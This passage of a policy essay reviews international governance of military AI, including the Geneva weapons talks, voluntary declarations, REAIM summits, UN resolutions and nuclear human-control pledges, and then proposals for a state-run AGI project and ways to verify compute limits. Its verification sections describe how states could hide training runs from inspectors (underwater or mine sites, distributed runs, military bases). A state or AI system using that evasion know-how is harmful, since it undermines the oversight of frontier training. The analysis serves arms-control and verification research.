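Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already covers weapons development. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not, though the Pentagon conducts similar reviews under its own policy.

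Government lawyers reviewing the radar-hunting drone would first check whether any treaty bans it and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They would then ask whether commanders can aim it at lawful targets and limit its effects, which depends on how often it mistakes something else for its target. If it mistakes airport radars for military ones, they might approve it only for use far from airports.

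A single legal review may not be enough for a drone that uses AI, because a software update can change what the drone attacks. The experts dropped a provision on reviews after modification, and both the United States and France listed the subject as work still to be done. The elements mention legal reviews, but Türkiye insisted that each state would carry them out according to its own obligations.

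Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their findings, and few do. As with the Pentagon's senior review, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers have ever rejected a weapon. States could publish their procedures and the number of weapons they rejected or restricted without revealing much to an enemy. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they comply with the law, which might produce some of this information.

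### Defining AI weapons by their behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, machine-learning and military researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, think the Geneva talks are using the wrong definition. They would give a system extra scrutiny if it met both of these tests:

1. It can't work without AI methods such as neural networks, and these bring risks of their own, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain or losing accuracy after deployment.
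2. The AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight.

The results differ from Geneva's in both directions. The table applies the two approaches to four systems.

| System | Geneva description | Researchers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s that homes in on radar | Covered: it picks its own target | Not covered: simple tracking without modern AI |
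| A drone that recognises and attacks vehicles with a neural network | Covered | Covered |
| Maven or Lavender | Not covered: a person approves each strike | Covered: AI advises on whom or what to strike |
| A remotely piloted armed drone that uses AI only to navigate | Not covered | Not covered: AI has no part in the decision to attack |

The United States, by contrast, argued against technical criteria in a 2024 submission to the UN. It said a definition should depend on the function a machine performs, because advances in technology may make criteria about its sophistication obsolete. The researchers' second test is also about function, so the dispute is over the first. An old weapon with simple software can also kill the wrong people. But testers can more easily predict how a simple tracker will fail, so there is a case for extra testing where the AI is opaque.

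The researchers prefer that a standing international body, rather than a fixed treaty, set the tests. Member states would agree on benchmarks, such as how much accuracy a system may lose in a new environment, and update them as the technology changed. This suits software better than a treaty that takes years to amend. However, membership would be voluntary and each government would test its own systems, so a state could judge its own results, much as it does under Article 36.

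The researchers also want outright bans on AI that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons and on "AI generals", which give orders to human soldiers. They defend the second ban by saying command should stay under "meaningful human control", the phrase they had criticised as impossible to measure.

### The military AI that stays outside

Even the strongest treaty on the Geneva agenda would leave out much of the AI that armies now use. The talks don't cover decision-support systems such as Maven, tools that transcribe intercepted calls, or models that help staff plan operations. The convention deals with conventional weapons in armed conflict, so it also excludes nuclear command and police work. States discuss military uses of AI beyond weapons separately, in the General Assembly. At the experts' last session, campaigners held a side event on what the talks leave out, according to the UN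 disarmament office, UNODA.

The boundary could also influence how armies design their systems. If a treaty strictly limited weapons that attack without approval, an army could avoid the limits by adding an approval step. Even the 20-second checks reported for Lavender would keep a system outside the Geneva description.

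## Voluntary declarations on military AI

Several voluntary declarations cover the targeting software and intelligence tools that the Geneva talks leave out. They apply to almost all military uses of AI, from Project Maven to payroll. No court or treaty body enforces them, and a government that endorses one can stop following it at any time.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce its text with a commentary in a paper of the same title. Both were Pentagon officials, and Steene had helped develop the declaration. They stress that the declaration adds nothing to any state's legal obligations and is meant as the beginning of a process.

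Endorsements of the declaration came quickly at first, with 32 by 1 November 2023 and 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). By March 2024 there were 54, and the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries, who planned three working groups (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). China, Russia and Israel had not endorsed the declaration by August 2024 (Rosen, *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, 2024).

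It is unclear whether the United States still works on the declaration. Since 2025 it has voted against a UN resolution on military AI, stayed away from the talks the resolution set up, and declined to endorse the latest summit text. These actions do not withdraw its endorsement of the declaration, but endorsers commit to promoting the declaration in other forums, and the United States now opposes or avoids the main ones.

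### Ten measures and what an outsider could check

Much of the declaration closely follows the Pentagon's own rules, so Washington was largely asking other governments to adopt what it had already told its own forces to do. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles, and they cite the senior review in Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight that measure C calls for.

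The last column of this table is a judgement about what a state could show without revealing secrets.

| Measure | Stage it concerns | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| A. Armed forces adopt the principles | All stages | A published policy |
| B. States take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use lawful | Design and use | The review procedure, but rarely a result |
| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Development and deployment | Who must approve a system, and how many they turned down |
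| D. States minimise unintended bias | Data and design | Very little without the data |
| E. Staff take appropriate care | All stages | Almost nothing |
| F. Defence staff can audit methods, data, design and documentation | Data, design and audit | Whether an audit office exists |
| G. Users and those who approve use get training | Use | Course outlines and numbers trained |
| H. Each system has explicit, well-defined uses | Design | A list of uses for unclassified systems |
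| I. States test systems throughout their life | Testing and monitoring | Test methods, but seldom scores |
| J. Safeguards limit failures, for example by letting staff switch a system off | Design and use | A demonstration, or the aftermath of a failure |

Measures D, F, H and I deal most directly with development. Measure F has the most to do with oversight, but its wording covers only audits by a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks explain that the measure does not suggest that anyone outside the defence establishment should be able to audit systems, which leaves out parliaments, civilian auditors and foreign governments.

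Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, calls this "internal transparency" and expects armies to accept it far more readily than external transparency. Internal transparency still has some value, because a military lawyer who can read the training records is better placed than the lawyers Deeks describes, who can't tell what a model's output depends on.

Six of the ten measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". The commentary sensibly defends this wording, since a payroll tool doesn't need the same testing as a missile. But each state decides for itself what is appropriate. If the overdue update of Directive 3000.09 removes most of the senior review, the United States could still say it complies with measure C.

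The declaration also covers only military organisations. Rosen points out that this leaves out the CIA, even when it uses AI to find targets for military action.

Endorsers promised to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but they mostly publish policy. In November 2023 the Pentagon released a toolkit for assessing AI projects, and a year later Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Both governments were already working on such rules, so the declaration may not have prompted either document. The documents describe what staff should do, so they provide some evidence that the governments are carrying out measure A and very little that they are carrying out the others.

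GAO's October 2026 audit is probably the best public evidence of what any endorser actually does, and it was conducted independently of the declaration. GAO found that some officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after fielding, which bears directly on measure I. GAO has a legal right to the Pentagon's records, and citizens of other endorsing states would need an auditor with similar access to learn as much.

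### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also brings in companies and academics. Each summit produced a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
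| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 of roughly 90 present | Endorsed | Did not |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 on the day, 45 by July | Did not | Did not |

The Seoul figures are from TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*, which reported that about 30 governments sent a representative but did not back the text. The count for the day of signing in A Coruña is from Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, and the later count is from the Spanish foreign ministry's list of endorsers, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

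Politics explains part of the drop. Attendees told Reuters (Waldersee, 2026) that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, adds that the hosts had planned the summit for late 2025 and lost momentum through the delay. Fear of Russia may also have played a part, since Finland is the only one of the five countries that moved to leave the landmine treaty in 2025 to appear on the Spanish list of signatories. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Ukraine is on the list too.

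The REAIM text, which fewer states endorsed, is fairly practical. It asks states to limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and consider digital forensics to investigate failures. It says decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it. It also warns that advances in AI, up to superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking it.

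In 2025, a global commission set up by the summits made five core recommendations, but RSIS finds only two of them in the text. The states left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul text had at least mentioned human control in the nuclear field. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear powers on the list, even though the states left out the binding agreement.

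The third summit ended without any sign of a fourth. RSIS thinks any future summit should focus on carrying out the existing texts, which seems right because a new document would mostly repeat the first three.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI on 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, and the United States voted in favor. The resolution, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including development.

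A year later, the United States reversed its position and voted against the second resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. According to the United Nations, the resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Explaining its vote, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

The resolution asserts almost no control. Its main practical step, as UNODA describes it, was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, followed by a factual summary. The Dutch delegation designed the resolution to be mild, telling the Assembly's disarmament committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national approaches, according to a UN transcript. The United States' objection makes more sense as a worry about where such meetings could lead. But the United States called its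 own 2023 declaration a first step in a process, so its real objection is probably to the UN's role.

UN delegates met from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States, and considered the Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, 2025), which summarises the opportunities and dangers governments see and lists existing proposals for rules. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), they discussed Maven's role in the war with Iran, and many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions about killing people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants agreed on little beyond the need for further talks.

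On 30 October 2026, the UN disarmament committee approved a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour, Uyen Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which will probably give states a chance to continue their talks. This dialogue is close to the permanent forum that the states at A Coruña left out.

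Support for the resolutions has risen each year, while support for the summit texts has fallen. The two are hard to compare because a vote for more talks commits a government to even less than the A Coruña text does, and diplomats can cast it without travelling to a summit.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded the commitment in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no agreement. The commitment was still notable because China had declined to endorse the Seoul text two months earlier.

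The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose software analyses satellite data and reports that 200 missiles are on the way, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A person would still make the decision, but would rely almost entirely on the software's output. Neither leader promised anything about early warning, or about how advisers should check such a report.

No nuclear-armed state voted for a broader proposal that Mexico put forward in 2025. The UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), dealt with AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It called for human control and oversight of those systems until states eliminate the weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the United States, Russia,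 Britain and France among the opponents at the committee stage.

Three of those four had already made a similar commitment voluntarily. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes the votes to nuclear powers' dislike of any outside conditions on their arsenals. The text's reference to eliminating the weapons probably added to their opposition.

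It is unclear whether the American and Chinese governments added anything to the Lima commitment when they met in 2026. Their public positions on AI have moved apart. At the Security Council in September, the United States rejected global governance of AI while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, CNews reported. At a conference in early December, 75 states that support abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep the weapons under full human control, according to ETV Bharat. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

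### Do voluntary norms lead to binding law?

Supporters of voluntary texts say that states can agree on terms and practices first and turn them into law later. The best precedent is the declaration of principles on outer space, which the General Assembly adopted in 1963. Four years later, states put much of it into the Outer Space Treaty. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute told TRT World that if the process moves too fast, many countries may not want to take part.

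Rosen prefers policy to treaties, arguing that states won't ban tools that may prove decisive and that outsiders could hardly police a ban, because a weapon looks the same whether or not its AI mode is on. Rosen adds that policy can cover things the law of armed conflict was not written for, such as intelligence software that only contributes to an operation.

The opposing worry is that governments will cite a voluntary text when others ask for a treaty. The American preference for a non-binding text in Geneva is consistent with this worry. The 2023 declaration does not promise a treaty. Its aim is "strong international norms of responsible behavior", which a government could pursue indefinitely. The Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles has remained voluntary since 2002.

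The endorsements give only limited support to the worry that voluntary declarations take the place of binding law. Four of the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations in Geneva (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) also endorsed the A Coruña text, and Austria agreed to help chair the working groups of the American declaration. For these governments, at least, signing a voluntary text has not replaced calls for a treaty. The governments that block a treaty would very likely do so even if there were no declarations. Russia, for example, blocks one without having endorsed the American declaration.

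The stronger criticism of voluntary texts is that they no longer win over powers that would reject a binding one, which was supposed to justify their weakness. Both the United States and China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, but by 2026 neither would endorse its successor, which was also voluntary. A government leaving the landmine treaty must give six months' notice and explain its reasons, whereas the United States went from leading diplomacy on military AI to opposing much of it without having to notify anyone.

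Marijan would make commitments binding for the most dangerous uses, such as decisions about force, and supplement them with voluntary measures and information exchange. This division is reasonable. Words like "appropriate care" would make poor law, but a treaty could adopt the requirement to test a system within defined uses almost unchanged.

### What states could disclose safely

Full openness would be dangerous because, as Marijan notes, details of how a system works can show an enemy how to poison its data. But states disclose little now and could share much more without going that far. REAIM suggests sharing national policies and methods for legal reviews, holding joint exercises, arranging visits to research centres, and setting up crisis communications, all voluntary and subject to national security.

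The easiest step is to publish review procedures and aggregate results, as states could also do for Article 36 reviews. The Pentagon's procedure is already public, but that alone doesn't show anyone follows it. Yearly counts of how many systems reviewers approved, sent back or exempted would be better evidence. Counting the exemptions would take the Pentagon little work, because it must already notify Congress of each waiver.

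Exchanging test methods requires more care. The owner of the hypothetical drone that hunts for enemy radar could tell other governments that testers tried it against decoys, in unfamiliar terrain and in bad weather, and explain how they counted errors. It should keep the scores secret, because an enemy who learned that the drone mistakes one type of decoy for a radar would buy that decoy. The methods could also help a rival improve its own systems. Both sides gain if the other's early-warning software stops raising false alarms, but few defence ministries would want to help a rival's drones hit more accurately. States could therefore start by exchanging methods for testing warning systems, navigation and collision avoidance.

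Notifying other states of incidents would probably do the most to prevent a war. The A Coruña text recommends incident reporting inside each country but not notification between states. If an uncrewed patrol boat misread its position, crossed into another country's waters and rammed a coastguard vessel, the other government would have to guess whether someone had ordered it. Within the hour, the state that owned the boat could explain that the boat had malfunctioned, that no one had given the order, and that it had recalled the rest of the fleet.

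A government could lie in such a message and call a deliberate attack a fault. But the recipient could compare the message with its own radar data and check whether the other boats turned back. Rivals have kept up this kind of contact before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, and their naval officers then met privately every year to review incidents, even during some of the worst years of the Cold War.

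## Proposals for a state-run frontier AI project, and how other states could check one

No government can check what a secret AI laboratory in another country is building as readily as a navy can check a rival's explanation of a stray patrol boat against its own radar. This would be a much bigger problem if governments led the development of frontier models themselves, as some American officials have proposed, than it is while companies develop the models and governments buy them.

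### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains the best-known proposal, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. The advisory commission's 12 members approved the report unanimously. They defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and also better than the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are two very different goals, so it would be hard to tell when the project had succeeded.

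The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders. A chipmaker has to fill a DX-rated order ahead of its commercial ones.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, told Axios (2025) that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. A state-run project of this kind could go ahead without nationalisation, with the government setting the goal, paying for the work and controlling the secrets while company engineers did much of the building.

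Kuiken mainly argues that the United States has to be first. He thinks it should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't count on intelligence agencies for a warning. A government could also guard a project better than most companies can. The consultancy Gladstone AI found in 2025 that cheap attacks could disable top AI data centres for months and that spies could steal their models, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it "might be better if building AGI" were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

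Critics worry that an American project to beat China to AGI would itself start a race. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But the commission's report, almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only a few times, always in connection with its own recommendation, and gives no evidence of such a Chinese programme. China might have a secret programme, but if it didn't, an announced American one would have given its leaders a good reason to start. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang added that a rival facing permanent inferiority might sabotage the project rather than wait for it to succeed. Being first may not help for long either. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after the United States did, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project.

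Outside safety review would probably be weaker too. Independent researchers find many faults in commercial models by using them, but only people with clearances could examine a classified one. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman to restrain his use of the bomb, but it went through official channels and never reached him.

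When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. American ownership would not help if nobody could control the system.

The last objection concerns concentrated power. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in both cases one person makes decisions that could harm millions. A state project would not obviously improve on this, since it would move the decisions from several competing executives to a single president who also commands the armed forces. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues that calls for central control follow every technological revolution, and that the United States should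 refuse them this time as well.

### What the US government already has

The US government has no known project to build AGI. Congress has asked only for a Pentagon committee to study the subject. The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which is meant to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It draws on the department's 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists (Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*).

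*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several agencies are contributing to the mission. Its $5 billion is about one-eighteenth of Alphabet's capital spending in 2025. The mission had 297 projects by the end of its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the title is less alarming than it sounds.

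Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, complained that people describe it as too centred on AI, when the point is to use AI for science and engineering (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). Its partners include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026)).

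Genesis includes some of what a state project would need. Its teams are building AI supercomputers and preparing federal data for training new models. Jamison reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, will focus on classified AI development. The Pentagon's AI Arsenal, if Congress funds it, and the secure computing centres planned under the June 2026 memorandum could supply more.

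Training a model on classified data requires more secrecy than running a commercial model on a classified network, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them when prompted in the right way. Officials would therefore have to treat the trained model itself as secret and limit who could use or test it. Israel's Unit 8200 has already trained a language model on intercepted conversations. In the United States, public sources describe plans for classified AI development but contain little about which models agencies have trained or what classified data they used.

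The government can also get early access to discoveries without owning a laboratory. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods.

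This secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing a way to break codes before people can replace them would do a lot of damage. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and outsiders can't tell what it did with the advance notice. The arrangement also limits the government's control over the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to the AFP story *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) in Khaleej Times, but they appear to be continuing it. The agency could probably have ordered a state-run laboratory to stop.

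### Why an exemption for state laboratories would matter

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, but copied the Council of Europe's exclusion of national defence. An American company that reached the limit could do its next run under a Pentagon contract, with the same staff and chips, and the treaty would no longer apply. A Chinese company could do the same. Each government would know this and would have to plan as if the other were exceeding the limit. The exemption would also push the riskiest work into the places with the least outside review.

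Supporters of a military exemption usually argue that no army will let foreigners inspect its laboratories, so a treaty with the exemption is better than no treaty. This argument has some merit today, because companies do nearly all the known frontier training. A treaty covering only companies would at first cover nearly all of it, but the exemption would become more valuable every year.

A narrower exemption might work better. It would let armies keep their uses of AI secret but require them to train large models only at inspected sites. An army would lose little operational secrecy if a rival knew that it had trained a large model but not what the model was for. Governments might still refuse, because they would have to reveal how much computing power they had and roughly when they used it.

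### What treaty drafts propose

The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

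- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Governments restrict research that would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

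These limits depend on the size of the training run and the number of chips, whoever owns them, so they would also bind a defence laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. This reflects the two states' power, but it also puts those most able to run a secret project in charge of the rules. The draft lets each verify the other's compliance independently, which reduces the problem.

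Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023, would have member governments run one shared, highly secure laboratory and ban advanced AI development everywhere else, including in their own national laboratories. In principle, this removes the problem of exempt military projects, but rival states would have to agree on who works at the shared laboratory and who gets its results.

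Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but only five include protection for whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. The paper covers only the technical feasibility of the measures and leaves out disputes about sovereignty, which would probably cause the most trouble at a military site.

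Actual diplomacy is much more modest. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The consultant Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents to them.

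In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The reported agreement is broader than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but neither government can verify that the other is complying. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so a treaty with inspectors is unlikely soon.

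### Checking a state project, step by step

**Declaring sites.** Each government would list every site with more than an agreed number of chips, along with its owner and power supply. Declarations alone wouldn't expose hidden sites, but they would make any undeclared site a violation, whatever its purpose. Rivals could also use the list to target spying or missile strikes, a real drawback if Gladstone is right about how easy the sites are to sabotage. Governments already know how to make such declarations, because nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have used them for decades.

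Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records and track new chips from the factory. This is practical because production is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking would reveal who buys chips and how many they order. It would work well for new chips but not for the millions already sold.

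**Power meters and network taps.** Meters on the power supply can indicate what kind of work a chip is doing without reading its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia chips, including some in which training was hidden inside a declared service for users. Network taps, which intercept traffic to and from the chips, could reveal links to undeclared machines. However, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* explains that the taps need to intercept all or nearly all of the communication.

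These methods would expose when a site is busy, and a sudden rise in an intelligence agency's computing could give away an operation. They are still mostly at the research stage. But they would make cheating risky for a state afraid of exposure, because it would have to hide every instance.

Inspectors on site can count chips, check seals and cameras, and compare the building with its plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing buildings with their plans because nuclear inspectors already do this to look for hidden rooms. Inspection is a mature practice, but inspectors on a military base might see sensitive things unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. This is cheap for new sites but expensive once they are built, so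 governments would have to decide soon.

States would also have to decide who inspects. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, the parties to past agreements between two states inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while 47.4 percent of multilateral agreements used an institution's inspectors. An American-Chinese agreement would probably start with mutual inspection, but a treaty with a hundred members could hardly manage it because there would be so many pairs of states.

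Inspectors could check what a computation was for by rerunning parts of it. The developer would save the model's state at intervals during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments to see whether the declared data and code produce the same result. If 5 percent of the segments were misreported, rerunning 60 would give a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one. Inspectors would need the training data and the model, or a cryptographic method that checks the work without revealing them. Such methods are not ready for frontier training runs.

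Even with a perfect rerun, inspectors who couldn't read the training data would learn the size of the run but little about its purpose. Training a model on intelligence reports involves much the same arithmetic as training one on novels. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores, and most of that computation looks like answering users.

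States could also check one another's projects through whistleblowers and interviews, which can reveal undeclared sites and unlogged work. These methods need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that they will be critical if states need verification soon. However, an American who told foreign inspectors about a classified project could go to prison, and a Chinese scientist would risk at least as much. A treaty would have to oblige each state to protect people who make such reports, and scientists would have to trust that protection.

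In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to speed up the development of verification technology now, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worthwhile. This seems sensible, because the methods that are still immature are the ones that would show inspectors less of the information they don't need for verification.

### How large a hidden site would be

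A government would need chips, electricity and time to break MIRI's proposed limit. The table assumes that an H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that training uses 40 percent of that. It also uses Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 1 kilowatt per chip and Scher and colleagues' 2025 price.

| H100 chips | Power | Cost of chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
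|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | $3.1 billion | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $310 million | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | $31 million | 1 month | 8 years |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | $0.5 million | 5 years | 500 years |

The largest site would contain some 12,500 servers and use as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes. Nearly all of that energy would leave the building as heat, through cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. If the operators burned gas instead of using the public grid, they would need roughly 400 tonnes a day, delivered by pipeline or a steady stream of tankers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, and this site would be ten times that size.

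The chips might be easier to hide than the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. A site with 100,000 chips would need only about half a percent of the world's stock.

A state could try to hide an AI data center underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that housing 100,000 H100 chips this way is technically possible but very difficult. Few factories make the pressure vessels, and anyone can track the ships that lay power cables, so the best time to detect such a site is during construction. A data center in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

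A state may find it simpler to put a frontier AI project on a military base, which already has guards, restricted airspace and a reason to use a lot of power. A rival would see a large data centre there by satellite but not know whether it was training a forbidden model or processing drone video. Finding the building could be easier than learning what it was used for, which would depend on whether anyone had a right to go inside.

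### When less computing is enough

The most serious technical objection is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the limit of reliable satellite detection, and 3,700 in three. By then the site could fit in an ordinary warehouse, and far more governments and companies could afford one.

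A developer could also split a training run across many small sites. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips would draw a megawatt each, and a satellite analyst would have little reason to examine any of them closely. The sites would have to exchange data constantly, which slows training and creates traffic that could be detected, but methods for distributed training are improving. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that regulations must therefore also be designed to detect and prevent distributed runs.

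Koopmanschap and Barten think falling compute needs damage some checks more than others. Inspectors can still monitor each chip at a known site, and chip factories remain enormous, but finding hidden sites becomes intractable. If so, it matters a great deal when states start tracking chips, because someone may later have to find any chip sold before then. Chips also wear out, so a hidden stock would slowly lose its value if its owner couldn't replace it.

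Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into more efficient methods and allowing for lower thresholds. MIRI also relies on chip monitoring and research limits to answer the objection that countries would cheat. The research limits are much harder to enforce against a state, because a new training method can fit in a few pages and inspectors can't detect it with physical measurements or satellite images.

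### What biological and nuclear treaties show

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes.

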